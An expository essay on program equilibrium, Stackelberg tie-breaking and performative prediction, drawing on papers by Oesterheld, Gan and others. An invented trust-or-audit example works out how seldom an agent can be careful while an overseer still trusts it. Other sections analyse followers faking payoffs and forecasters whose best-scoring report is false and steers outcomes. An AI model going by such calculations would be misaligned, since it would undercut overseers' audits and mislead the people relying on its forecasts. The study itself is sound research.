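Löb's theorem can also lead an agent who is playing alone to make the worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If *P* were provable, the program would take the $5. The second half of *P* would then also be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, and the program always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

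A different program, which acts on the shortest proof it finds about both bills, takes the $10 in this simple case. Consistent with the view, each program's code settles the outcome, but a programmer could easily write the first program without foreseeing what it would do.

### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to let programs simulate each other without running forever. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

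Suppose ε = 0.1 and the program meets a copy of itself. Each level of simulation has a 10% chance of being the last, so a run has 1/0.1 = 10 levels on average, counting the first. About 12% of runs go deeper than 20 levels, but a run ends with probability 1. The last level returns "cooperate", and each level above copies it, so both programs cooperate.

The probabilities show what happened to the other consistent outcomes. The two programs now satisfy

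*x* = 0.1 + 0.9*y* and *y* = 0.1 + 0.9*x*.

The chance that the first program defects is therefore 0.9 times the chance that the second does, and vice versa. This gives 1 − *x* = 0.81(1 − *x*), which is true only if *x* = 1. A 10% chance of cooperating outright thus rules out mutual defection and every mixture of cooperation and defection. Only one program needs this feature if the other simply copies, because then 1 − *x* = 0.9(1 − *x*), which also requires *x* = 1.

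An opponent can't profit by defecting either. If it cooperates with probability *z*, it earns 1 − *z* + 3(0.1 + 0.9*z*) = 1.3 + 1.7*z* on average, which is 3 if it always cooperates and 1.3 if it never does. For a general ε, it earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*z*, so cooperation remains a best response as long as ε is no more than 2/3.

However, against a program that always defects, the grounded program gets 0.9 on average, while defecting would get it 1. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces that loss to 0.01 but raises the average depth to 100 levels. Filan found this back-and-forth wasteful compared with a proof. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

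### Three or more players

With three players, the grounded program no longer stops reliably. If it simulates both opponents 90% of the time, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so their number tends to grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation there are. Each simulation receives the sequence with some of its first entries removed, so all the branches stop at the same number.

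Programs built this way can simulate the earlier rounds of a repeated game and punish anyone who defected in them. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could limit her to.

Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all of these outcomes. Oesterheld illustrated the problem to Filan with a player called Alice, who occasionally defects, using private random numbers to decide when. The other two players simulate her with different numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. If punishing her takes both of them, she may go unpunished. Cooper and colleagues show that this problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's acts.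 It is still an open question which outcomes such programs can sustain in other games.

### When the predictor can't read the policy

The investor who always keeps her shares doesn't need the forecaster to know her policy, because his forecast affects her only through what she does. A committed one-boxer, however, finds Box B empty if the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes. Her policy prevents that prediction only if the predictor can tell that she has it.

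Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other. They consider the case where each author could replace their program with one that acts differently, without changing anything the opponent's program observes. They prove that the equilibria in which nobody randomises between programs then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, because a program can't reward its opponent for cooperating if a defector would look the same to it.

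When players are partly transparent to each other, cooperation may depend on how strongly each player's design affects the other's behaviour. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), players adjust numerical settings that can influence both players' acts. For symmetric games in which each player has two possible acts, Todorov and colleagues derive the exact strength of influence at which selfish learning switches from defection towards cooperation.

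Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that programs such as CliqueBot don't maximise anything. They follow their code, and their authors weigh up the alternatives. The claim that the agent chose its own responses is then a claim about the author, and a program whose author chose badly can't fix the mistake once play begins.

### When the other side designs its program too

An agent's policy can narrow the consistent outcomes to one only in combination with the opponent's policy. Suppose that one author submits the grounded program with ε = 0.1, and the other submits its mirror image, which defects outright 10% of the time and otherwise copies. If the first program cooperates with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.9*y* and *y* = 0.9*x*, which gives about 53% and 47%. The programs earn roughly 1.9 and 2.1. This is the only consistent outcome, but neither author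 aimed for it, and both could have earned 3. The second author would have done better to submit a cooperative program, but the first couldn't make them do so.

Programs that all aim at cooperation usually fare better. Oesterheld proved that the grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although the first simulates its opponent and the second looks for proofs. His note also covers a version of PrudentBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues designed to take advantage of opponents who cooperate with everyone. This version cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects.

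The grounded program with ε = 0.1 passes the second test if the required probability is at most 0.9. If PrudentBot's author sets it at 0.95, perhaps without discussing it with the other author, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded program copies that defection 90% of the time. PrudentBot's author then earns 1.3 and the other author earns 0.9, instead of 3 each.

Some equilibria are also unfair. Oesterheld told Filan that programs which compare source code can sustain an outcome where one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first program's author accepts this because the second program defects against anything else, which would leave her with at most 1. She chose her policy freely, but in response to one the other author had already chosen.

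In an earlier interview with Filan, Oesterheld remarked that tools for reaching good equilibria often create more equilibria, which typically makes it harder for agents to settle on one. He has since suggested that letting programs see less of each other might help. If a program learns only how similar its opponent is to itself, it can sustain fewer outcomes, and in some cases all the new ones are good.

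## Whether a small change of policy makes ties harmless

A 10% chance of cooperating outright was enough to stop two copying programs from defecting on each other. Game theorists who study commitment often claim that when another player is indifferent between two replies, even an arbitrarily small change of policy will make him strictly prefer the one that suits the agent. If they are right, the agent hardly needs to care about the selection rule, because she can remove the tie by barely changing her policy.

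### Leaders, followers and two conventions

The claim comes from work on Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds after learning it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used such games to study competition between a large firm and a small one. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists later uses in airport security, air marshal schedules and coast guard patrols. The leader may commit to a random policy, such as patrolling one area three days in four. The follower then knows the odds but not the outcome of any one draw. Here the agent is the leader, and the predictor is the follower, which reads her policy correctly and then does what is best for itself.

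In an invented example, an agent does a job carefully with probability *p* and carelessly otherwise. An overseer who knows *p* can trust the work or audit it.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer audits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is careful | Agent 2, overseer 1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Agent is careless | Agent 3, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |

On average, the overseer earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if it trusts the agent and 0 if it audits. The agent earns an average of 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* if the overseer trusts her and 0 if it audits.

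The overseer therefore audits if *p* is below 0.5 and trusts if *p* is above 0.5. The agent wants to be careful as rarely as the overseer will tolerate, so she sets *p* to exactly 0.5, where the overseer earns 0 either way. Her policy is then worth 2.5 if the overseer trusts her and 0 if it audits.

Under the strong convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour (benign selection), while under the weak convention he breaks them against her (adversarial selection). The leader's best policy under the strong convention is *p* = 0.5, which earns her 2.5. But at *p* = 0.51, the overseer gains 0.02 more from trusting her than from auditing, so it trusts her under either convention. She then earns 2.49, which is only 0.01 less, and no longer needs to know the selection rule. MacQueen and colleagues (2020) rely on this argument in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* when they adopt the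 strong convention, which they call "essentially without loss of generality".

The weak convention is also awkward because it may leave the agent with no best policy. The agent earns 2.499 at *p* = 0.501, 2.4999 at *p* = 0.5001, and nothing at *p* = 0.5. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives a similar case for players who account for risk. An optimistic equilibrium exists in that setting, but in an example with two actions per player, the pessimistic leader can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 without ever reaching it.

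*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) offers another reason for optimism about a single follower, which is that he is indifferent and so might as well help the leader. But he might as well harm her too, and the small change of policy is attractive because it works in both cases.

### When the highest and lowest payoffs agree

The change from 0.5 to 0.51 works because trusting is a best reply to every policy from 0.5 to 1, and the tie occurs only at the edge of that range, at 0.5. Games with more acts have the same structure in more dimensions. If the leader has three acts, for example, her possible policies form a triangle, and each of the follower's replies is best in some region of it. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that two such regions meet only at their borders, unless both replies give the follower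 the same payoff whatever the leader does. If the region of the reply she wants has an interior, the leader can move into it from the border. Her average payoff changes gradually as she shifts the probabilities, so a small move lowers it only slightly, if at all.

In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, and that in generic games the interval shrinks to a single number. To state this exactly, let *u*(*x*, *j*) be the leader's average payoff from policy *x* when the follower gives reply *j*, and let BR(*x*) be the set of the follower's best replies to *x*. The highest and lowest leader payoffs are

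*H* = max<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*j*∈BR(*x*)</sub> *u*(*x*, *j*) and *L* = sup<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*j*∈BR(*x*)</sub> *u*(*x*, *j*).

The theorem is that *H* = *L* for generic games. Both are 2.5 in the trust-or-audit game, even though a pessimist can only approach that value.

"Generic" here means almost all games. If every payoff were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the two values would agree with probability 1. The word excludes exact coincidences among the payoffs. These are more likely in decision problems that people write, because people choose the payoffs by hand and like round numbers. One example is the extortionist who loses nothing by attacking a company that refuses to pay, with *H* at $0 and *L* at −$100.

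Coincidences are also common when the follower's aim has only two levels, such as right or wrong. Bulinski and colleagues study followers of this kind, who are either satisfied or not. The numbers below define an instance of one of their games.

| | Follower replies left | Follower replies right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | Leader 0, follower satisfied | Leader 3, follower not satisfied |
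| Leader plays bottom | Leader 1, follower satisfied | Leader 2, follower satisfied |

If the leader always plays bottom, either reply satisfies the follower, and she gets 1 or 2 depending on which he chooses. If she gives top any chance, left becomes the only reply certain to satisfy him, and she gets no more than 1. So *H* is 2 and *L* is 1. MacQueen and colleagues write that a tiny change can "always cause the follower to strictly prefer one of their best responses". That is true in this game, but the only reply the change can make him prefer is left, which is worse for the leader. Birmpas and colleagues are more careful and write that a tiny change can "often" enforce the favourable reply.

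The leader's problem comes from reducing the follower's aim to two levels. Suppose the follower earned 2 for replying right to bottom, 1 for replying left to either act, and 0 for replying right to top. He would then strictly prefer right whenever she played bottom more than half the time, and she could earn almost 2.5.

### A test on random games

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured the loss from removing ties. In their model, the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower she faces, so she commits to a menu with one policy for each type. The follower then decides which type to imitate.

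They generated games by drawing payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1 and then setting the follower's interests partly against the leader's. Most tests had five types of follower, ten acts for the leader and five for the follower. One larger test had 50 types and 20 acts on each side. Every policy had to make the intended reply and the intended choice of type better for the follower than any alternative by a set margin. They varied this margin from 0.00001 to 0.1, on a scale where the follower's payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Each result is the average of 100 runs.

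With margins up to 0.001, the leader kept 100%, to the nearest percentage point, of what she would have earned under the strong convention. At 0.01 she kept 97% or 98%. At 0.1 she kept 61% to 79%, depending on the kind of menu, and in one setting 9 of the 100 games had no policy that met the requirement.

This is good evidence that removing a tie involves little loss in games without special structure. But we can learn little from it about how often ties are permanent, because payoffs drawn at random almost never coincide. Gan, Xu and colleagues remark that nobody would want a margin as large as 0.1 just to break ties. That margin is only 5% of the follower's range, though, and an agent might want that much protection from an overseer who makes mistakes.

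### How wide a margin the agent needs

At *p* = 0.51, the overseer loses only 0.02 by auditing, so a slight grudge or a small misreading of *p* could be enough to make it audit. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by letting the follower choose any reply that earns him less than *δ* below his best, and has the leader plan for whichever of these is worst for her. The model is the same whether he misjudged the policy, failed to find his best reply, or wants something other than what the leader believes.

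With *δ* = 0.2, the overseer might audit whenever trusting is ahead by less than 0.2. The agent needs 2*p* − 1 ≥ 0.2, so she sets *p* at 0.6 and earns 2.4. If the overseer could also choose a reply exactly 0.2 below its best, she would need *p* just above 0.6 and would again have no best policy. Gan, Han and colleagues therefore exclude replies exactly *δ* below the best, and they prove that a best robust policy then always exists.

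| Overseer's tolerance *δ* | How often the agent must be careful | Agent's guaranteed earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 2.49 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Above 1 | No policy is enough | 0 |

The leader's earnings fall slowly and then collapse at a point that depends on what Gan, Han and colleagues call the inducibility gap, Δ. The gap is the largest margin by which the leader can make any reply she chooses strictly best for the follower. In the trust-or-audit game Δ is 1, because an agent who is always careful makes trusting better by 1, and an agent who is always careless makes auditing better by 1.

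They prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and *δ* is below Δ, the leader loses at most *δ*/Δ compared with the strong convention. In the proof, she mixes two policies. She gives weight 1 − *δ*/Δ to the policy that is best under the strong convention, and the remaining weight to a policy that makes the intended reply best by Δ. The mixture makes that reply best by at least *δ*. For *δ* = 0.2, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which is the policy in the table. The leader therefore loses little by removing a tie if the follower's possible error is small compared with the gap Δ, but the guarantee no longer applies once the error reaches the gap.

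This recipe is also quick to compute. Finding the best robust policy can be much harder. Gan, Han and colleagues show that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from the number of replies open to the follower, so it doesn't arise for an agent whose overseer can only trust or audit.

Planning for near-best replies can make the selection rule matter again. The following game, with *δ* = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5, belongs to a family that Gan, Han and colleagues constructed.

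| Leader's act | Follower replies left | Follower replies right |
|---|---|---|
| First | Leader 0, follower 0.5 | Leader 0, follower 0 |
| Second | Leader 0.5, follower 0.5 | Leader 0.4, follower 0.5 |
| Third | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower 0.5 |

The leader earns 0.5 or 0.4 from her second act, depending on how the follower breaks the tie. To make left better for him by 0.2, she would have to play the first act 40% of the time, which would lower her earnings to 0.3. She does better to keep the tie, which guarantees her 0.4. Under her best robust policy, 0.1 of her earnings therefore depends on the selection rule, and in other games of this family the amount can be anything up to *δ*.

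If the leader has only two acts and *δ* is below the gap, she always has a best robust policy that earns the same however the follower chooses. With three or more acts she may not have one, and ruling out coincidences no longer helps, because a near-tie, unlike an exact tie, is not a coincidence. The follower's two payoffs from the second act could differ by 0.01 or 0.05, and he might still give either reply.

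### Why the best random policy rests on a tie

The leader can infer from *H* = *L* how much she can earn, but not whether the policy that is best under the strong convention is safe to use. Bulinski and colleagues call such a policy unstable if the follower has another best reply to it that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that in almost all games exactly one policy is best under the strong convention, and that it is either deterministic and stable or random and unstable.

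Within the region of policies where one reply is best for the follower, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as she moves in any direction, so it is highest at a corner. Each corner is either a deterministic policy or a point where the region meets another and the follower is indifferent. In the trust-or-audit game, trusting is the best reply from 0.5 to 1. The policy at 1 is deterministic and gives the leader 2, while the policy at 0.5 is random and gives her 2.5 if the follower trusts, but the follower is indifferent there. The tied replies would be equally good for the leader only by coincidence.

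Bulinski and colleagues illustrate this with a follower who earns 1 if he matches the leader's choice between two options and 0 if he doesn't. He is indifferent only if she chooses each option half the time. Her best policy is either to always choose the same option or to choose each half the time. When the half-and-half policy is best, it is stable only if her payoffs from his two replies are exactly equal. If her four payoffs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the half-and-half policy is best about 40% of the time, so the unstable case is common.

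They also put an upper bound on how often the tie is unimportant. Suppose the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −*W* and *W*. The probability that her best policy is random and that an unfavourable reply lowers her payoff by no more than *g* is at most a constant times *g*/*W*, where the constant depends only on how many acts the players have. The bound doesn't show that the loss is usually large, because the best policy may well be deterministic.

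The two theorems are compatible. An agent can come as close as she likes to 2.5, but she shouldn't adopt the policy selected under the strong convention. The closer she gets to that policy, the less the overseer loses by auditing her.

### When the follower hides the tie

To step away from a tie, the agent has to know where it is. The overseer earns only 0.02 when she is careful 51% of the time, so it would gain if she thought it was stricter. Suppose she learns its habits by trying different values of *p*, and it audits her whenever *p* is below 0.9. She will settle just above 0.9 and earn about 2.1, and the overseer will earn about 0.8. Stepping just above 0.9 reduces her earnings very little, but she has mistaken 0.9 for the tie, so she earns about 0.4 less than she would at 51%.

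Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower who controls what the leader learns can always efficiently compute which false payoffs to act out. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff, he can choose them so that the leader has a single best policy under the strong convention.

A leader who expects deception may prefer the less favourable side of a tie. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe an agency that patrols one of two conservation areas, and a poacher who is equally likely to be of type A or type B. If the agency splits its patrols evenly, type B is indifferent between the areas, and the agency averages 0 if he attacks area 1 and −0.005 if he attacks area 2. But if the agency steers type B to area 1, type A gains by imitating him, and the agency averages 0 overall. If the agency patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, type B attacks area 2 instead. Type A would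 then have to attack area 2 to imitate him, which type A doesn't want to do, so type A behaves truthfully and the agency averages almost 0.25 overall.

### Where no small change helps

An agent who can't randomise may be unable to make a small change. Suppose she must decide in advance which jobs in a batch to do carefully, and the overseer trusts or audits the batch as a whole. If there are two jobs, being careful in one creates the tie, and she can make the overseer strictly prefer trusting only by being careful in both, which lowers her earnings from 2.5 to 2 a job. With 100 jobs, she can be careful in 51 and earn 2.49 a job. The problem is therefore worst when the agent makes a single choice, as in most Newcomb-like problems. Bulinski and colleagues note that practical limits on patrols can have a similar effect in security games, where a defender may be unable to induce the attack she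 prefers by a tiny adjustment.

In generic games the follower has only one best reply to each deterministic policy, so an agent who never randomises will rarely face an exact tie. If she does, she has to accept it or make a large change to her policy.

If the follower is indifferent under every policy, no change of policy, small or large, can break the tie. In the smallest example from Gan, Han and colleagues, the leader has a single act and the follower has two replies. Both replies give him 1, but one gives her 1 and the other gives her 0. Her position is therefore worth 1 under the strong convention and 0 under the weak one.

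A leader with more acts may be able to choose a policy for which the tie matters less. In another of their games, the follower earns 1/2 from reply A or B whatever the leader does. Reply C earns him 1/2 against her safe act and 0 against the other two. The table shows what the leader earns.

| Leader's act | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
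| Safe | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the strong convention, the bold act looks best, but it earns only 1/4 if the follower gives reply B. A leader who guards against every reply, including those that would hurt the follower, plays safe and also gets 1/4. The middle act guarantees 1/2 against a follower whose reply is within *δ* of his best, for any *δ* up to 1/2. Gan, Han and colleagues use this difference of 1/4 to show that neither extreme can replace planning against near-best replies. The difference comes entirely from a permanent tie, so mixing a little of another act into the bold policy would not close it.

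The small change also fails when there are several outcomes and nobody is indifferent in any of them. Suppose two overseers each decide whether to trust the agent or audit her. Each earns 2*p* − 1 if both trust her, an overseer who trusts her alone earns −1, and auditing earns 0. If *p* is above 0.5, each overseer does better by making the same choice as the other, so they could both trust her or both audit her. This is true even if she is always careful. If she needs the trust of both to earn anything, her highest payoff is 2.5 and her lowest is 0, and slightly different payoffs would not close that gap.

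In such cases, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium instead of the best, since several followers may settle on one she dislikes. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) also assumes the worst equilibrium, but for followers who don't randomise, and finds that there may again be a value that her policies can approach but none can reach.

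One predictor is enough to create this situation if its prediction affects what it is predicting. Under the simple transparent-box rule, suppose an agent takes one box with probability *a* if B is full and *e* if B is empty. Suppose the predictor names one act and is correct if that act is at least as likely as the other. Predicting one box is then correct if *a* is at least 1/2, and predicting both boxes is correct if *e* is at most 1/2. Both predictions are correct for a quarter of the combinations of *a* and *e*. The agent who one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty has *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, so both predictions remain correct after a small change in her policy. Once the predictor has acted on either prediction, the other would usually be wrong.

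A small change could still help if the predictor compares the accuracy of the two predictions. If the agent raises *e* to 0.01, predicting one box is right every time and predicting both boxes is right 99% of the time. A predictor that picks the most accurate prediction would fill B, while one that accepts the first correct prediction it finds might not.

The form of the prediction matters too. If the predictor forecasts a probability *r* of one-boxing and fills B with that probability, this agent takes one box with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*e*. For any *e* above zero, that equals *r* only if *r* = 1, so every other forecast is ruled out, much as a small chance of cooperating outright did for the copying programs. A small change doesn't help the founder whose oracle could truthfully announce either 0.1 or 0.9. A slightly better product would raise both numbers a little, but there would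 still be two accurate forecasts.

In the variant where an accident empties B 1% of the time, an agent who doesn't know a yes-or-no predictor's selection rule can still rule out the bad prediction, but only by changing her policy a lot. She one-boxes whenever B is full, and slightly more than half the time when it is empty. A prediction that she takes both boxes would then be wrong more often than right, so the predictor fills B. She averages about 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $990,005. That is $5 more than always one-boxing earns, and $5 less than the conditional policy earns under benign selection.

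## What decides a trained predictor's choice

An agent who can't rule out a bad prediction without giving up much needs to know which prediction the predictor will make. If a programmer wrote the predictor by hand, its code may contain a tie-breaking rule that the agent can read. A trained predictor usually has no such rule. Its developers choose how to score its forecasts and how to adjust it after each score, and these choices can unintentionally determine which consistent prediction it makes.

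### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

In machine learning, making forecasts that change what they forecast is called performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020. Online recommendations can fulfil themselves because people click on whatever ranks highly, while traffic forecasts can defeat themselves because drivers crowd onto the recommended route (Hardt, 2026, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*).

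Developers often score forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is a common example. A forecaster who reports probability *p* pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> if the event happens and *p*<sup>2</sup> if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

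*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> measures inaccuracy, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event itself is. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, but a performative forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty by making the event very likely or very unlikely.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and worried readers withdraw their money. After a forecast of *p*, the true chance of a run is

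*f*(*p*) = *p* − (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.9).

| Forecast | True chance of a run after the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 0.045 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95.5% | 0.045 |

The consistent forecasts are 10%, 50% and 90%. A forecaster choosing among these for the best score would avoid 50% and be indifferent between the other two. The depositors would prefer 10%, because a run is nine times as likely after a forecast of 90% as after one of 10%.

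The tie arises because squared error treats a run and no run alike. It is also the kind of coincidence that generic games exclude. If the highest consistent forecast were 91% instead of 90%, its average error would be 0.082, and the forecaster would strictly prefer it. Breaking the tie this way doesn't help the depositors, because it favours whichever outcome is more predictable.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson use a similar bank example, with 60% as the middle forecast. They prove that a consistent forecast that lies between others never scores best under a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best score only to the true probability.

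### The best-scoring forecast can be false

A forecaster that cares only about its score may report an inconsistent forecast. In the table, a forecast of 0% has half the average error of a forecast of 10%, although the true chance of a run is 4.5% when the forecaster reports 0%. Reporting 0% adds only 0.002 to the average error for inaccuracy, and it lowers the uncertainty term from 0.09 to 0.043.

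This can happen even if there is only one consistent forecast. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.24 + 0.2*p, where p is the forecast, so that only a forecast of 30% matches the true chance. Its average squared error is 0.21. A forecast of 23.3% makes the true chance 28.7% but has an average error of only 0.207. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the world can respond to forecasts in some way that makes an inconsistent forecast score best. If that response were drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be consistent, except perhaps when it gave some outcome a probability of 0.

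They also limit how false the forecast can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast *p* differs from the true chance by at most *L* × |*p* − ½|, where *L* is the most the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. In the example above, *L* is 0.2 and the limit is 5.3 percentage points, which equals the actual gap. If *L* is 0.4, a forecaster may do best by reporting 0% for an event that then has a 20% chance of happening.

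With two outcomes, developers can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a different proper rule, but the rules Oesterheld and colleagues construct for this have very uneven stakes. To keep the error within one percentage point when *L* is 1, the penalty for a small error has to be about 4,000 times as large near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. They prove that the stakes vary exponentially in every rule with such a guarantee, so a program trained on one might forecast badly where the stakes are low.

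These rules also break the tie between 10% and 90%, but arbitrarily, because the score for a true forecast rises with the probability of whichever outcome the developers list first. The forecaster aims for about 90% if they list "run" first and about 10% if they list "no run" first. A developer who knew this could list "no run" first to protect depositors, but one who didn't might list "run" first and unintentionally steer the forecaster toward a bank run.

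With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has slight influence, the smallest limit on error that anyone can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random cases in which the outcome probabilities responded linearly to the forecast, and 948 finished within the time limit. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the consistent forecast. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of about 0.10. The forecast often has a great deal of influence in these toy worlds, so we can't use these figures to estimate how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

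Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest scoring only the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For the bank, that could be (*p* − *f*(*p*))<sup>2</sup>, the inaccuracy term without the uncertainty term. Nobody observes *f*(*p*) directly, but developers could estimate the distance by publishing the same forecast for two similar banks. If *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, and the two outcomes are independent, then (*p* − *y*<sub>1</sub>)(*p* − *y*<sub>2</sub>) equals (*p* − *f*(*p*))<sup>2</sup> on average. Under this score, the forecaster has no reason to report 0%. But the penalty is zero at 10%, 50% and 90%, so the forecaster also has no reason to choose one of these over another.

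### Training that ignores the forecaster's influence

Most training adjusts a program in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved its score. For the bank, the average penalty changes with the forecast at a rate of

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*),

where *f*′(*p*) is the rate at which the true chance responds to the forecast. The part 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) pulls the forecast towards the truth. The rest is the reward for moving the truth. At 10% the pull towards the truth is zero, but the reward term is 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54, so the forecaster can improve its score by going lower.

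Developers can leave out the reward term by treating the outcome as fixed data when they compute each step, using an operation called a stop-gradient. Training on a fixed set of past outcomes has the same effect, because the calculation doesn't include the readers' reactions. The forecast then stops changing only where *p* = *f*(*p*). Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable, because retraining on the outcomes it produces leads to the same forecast.

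Oesterheld and colleagues compare the two kinds of forecaster to players in two different games. A forecaster that maximises the full score is like the leader in a Stackelberg game, because it accounts for how the world will respond to its forecast. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient acts as if its move and the world's were simultaneous, so it gives its best reply to the world as it stands.

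Under stop-gradient training, the starting forecast decides which outcome the forecaster settles on, regardless of which is more predictable or better for depositors. If the newspaper replaces each forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it, a forecast that starts at 49% is followed by runs 48.8% of the time, so it falls and gradually approaches 10%, while one that starts at 51% approaches 90%. A developer whose first data came from a financial crisis could therefore end up with a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions keep the crisis going.

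Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the full score, because the forecasts are honest and nothing optimises the choice between them. That is a good reason to expect no deliberate steering, but it doesn't make a forecast of 10% any more likely than one of 90%.

### When the starting point stops mattering

Under some conditions, retraining leads to the same forecast wherever it starts. Results on *performative stability* usually require the forecaster's influence to be weak. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the standard theorem that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data's sensitivity to changes in the model is below a limit, which depends on the shape of the penalty. For simple forecasts under squared error, the true chance must move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. The bank breaks this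 condition near 50%, where the true chance moves by 1.16 points.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without such conditions, a stable model may not exist or may take too long to compute. If there are several stable models, a proof that learning converges near each one doesn't establish which one it reaches from a given start. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) points out this gap for learning agents.

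Hardt shows that repeated retraining can lead to the same prediction from any starting point, even when the forecaster's influence is strong. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 2, then 5, then 9.5, and the predictions keep growing. Suppose the developers then add a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, which makes each new prediction half what it would otherwise be. Starting from 0, the predictions become 1, 1.75 and 2.31, and they approach 4 from any starting point.

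The penalty makes the prediction inaccurate, since people watch for 8 minutes when the platform predicts 4. Hardt shows that developers can correct for this by using two rounds of retraining to work out how strong the feedback is. In this example, though, the only prediction that would match the outcome is −4 minutes, and watch time can't be negative.

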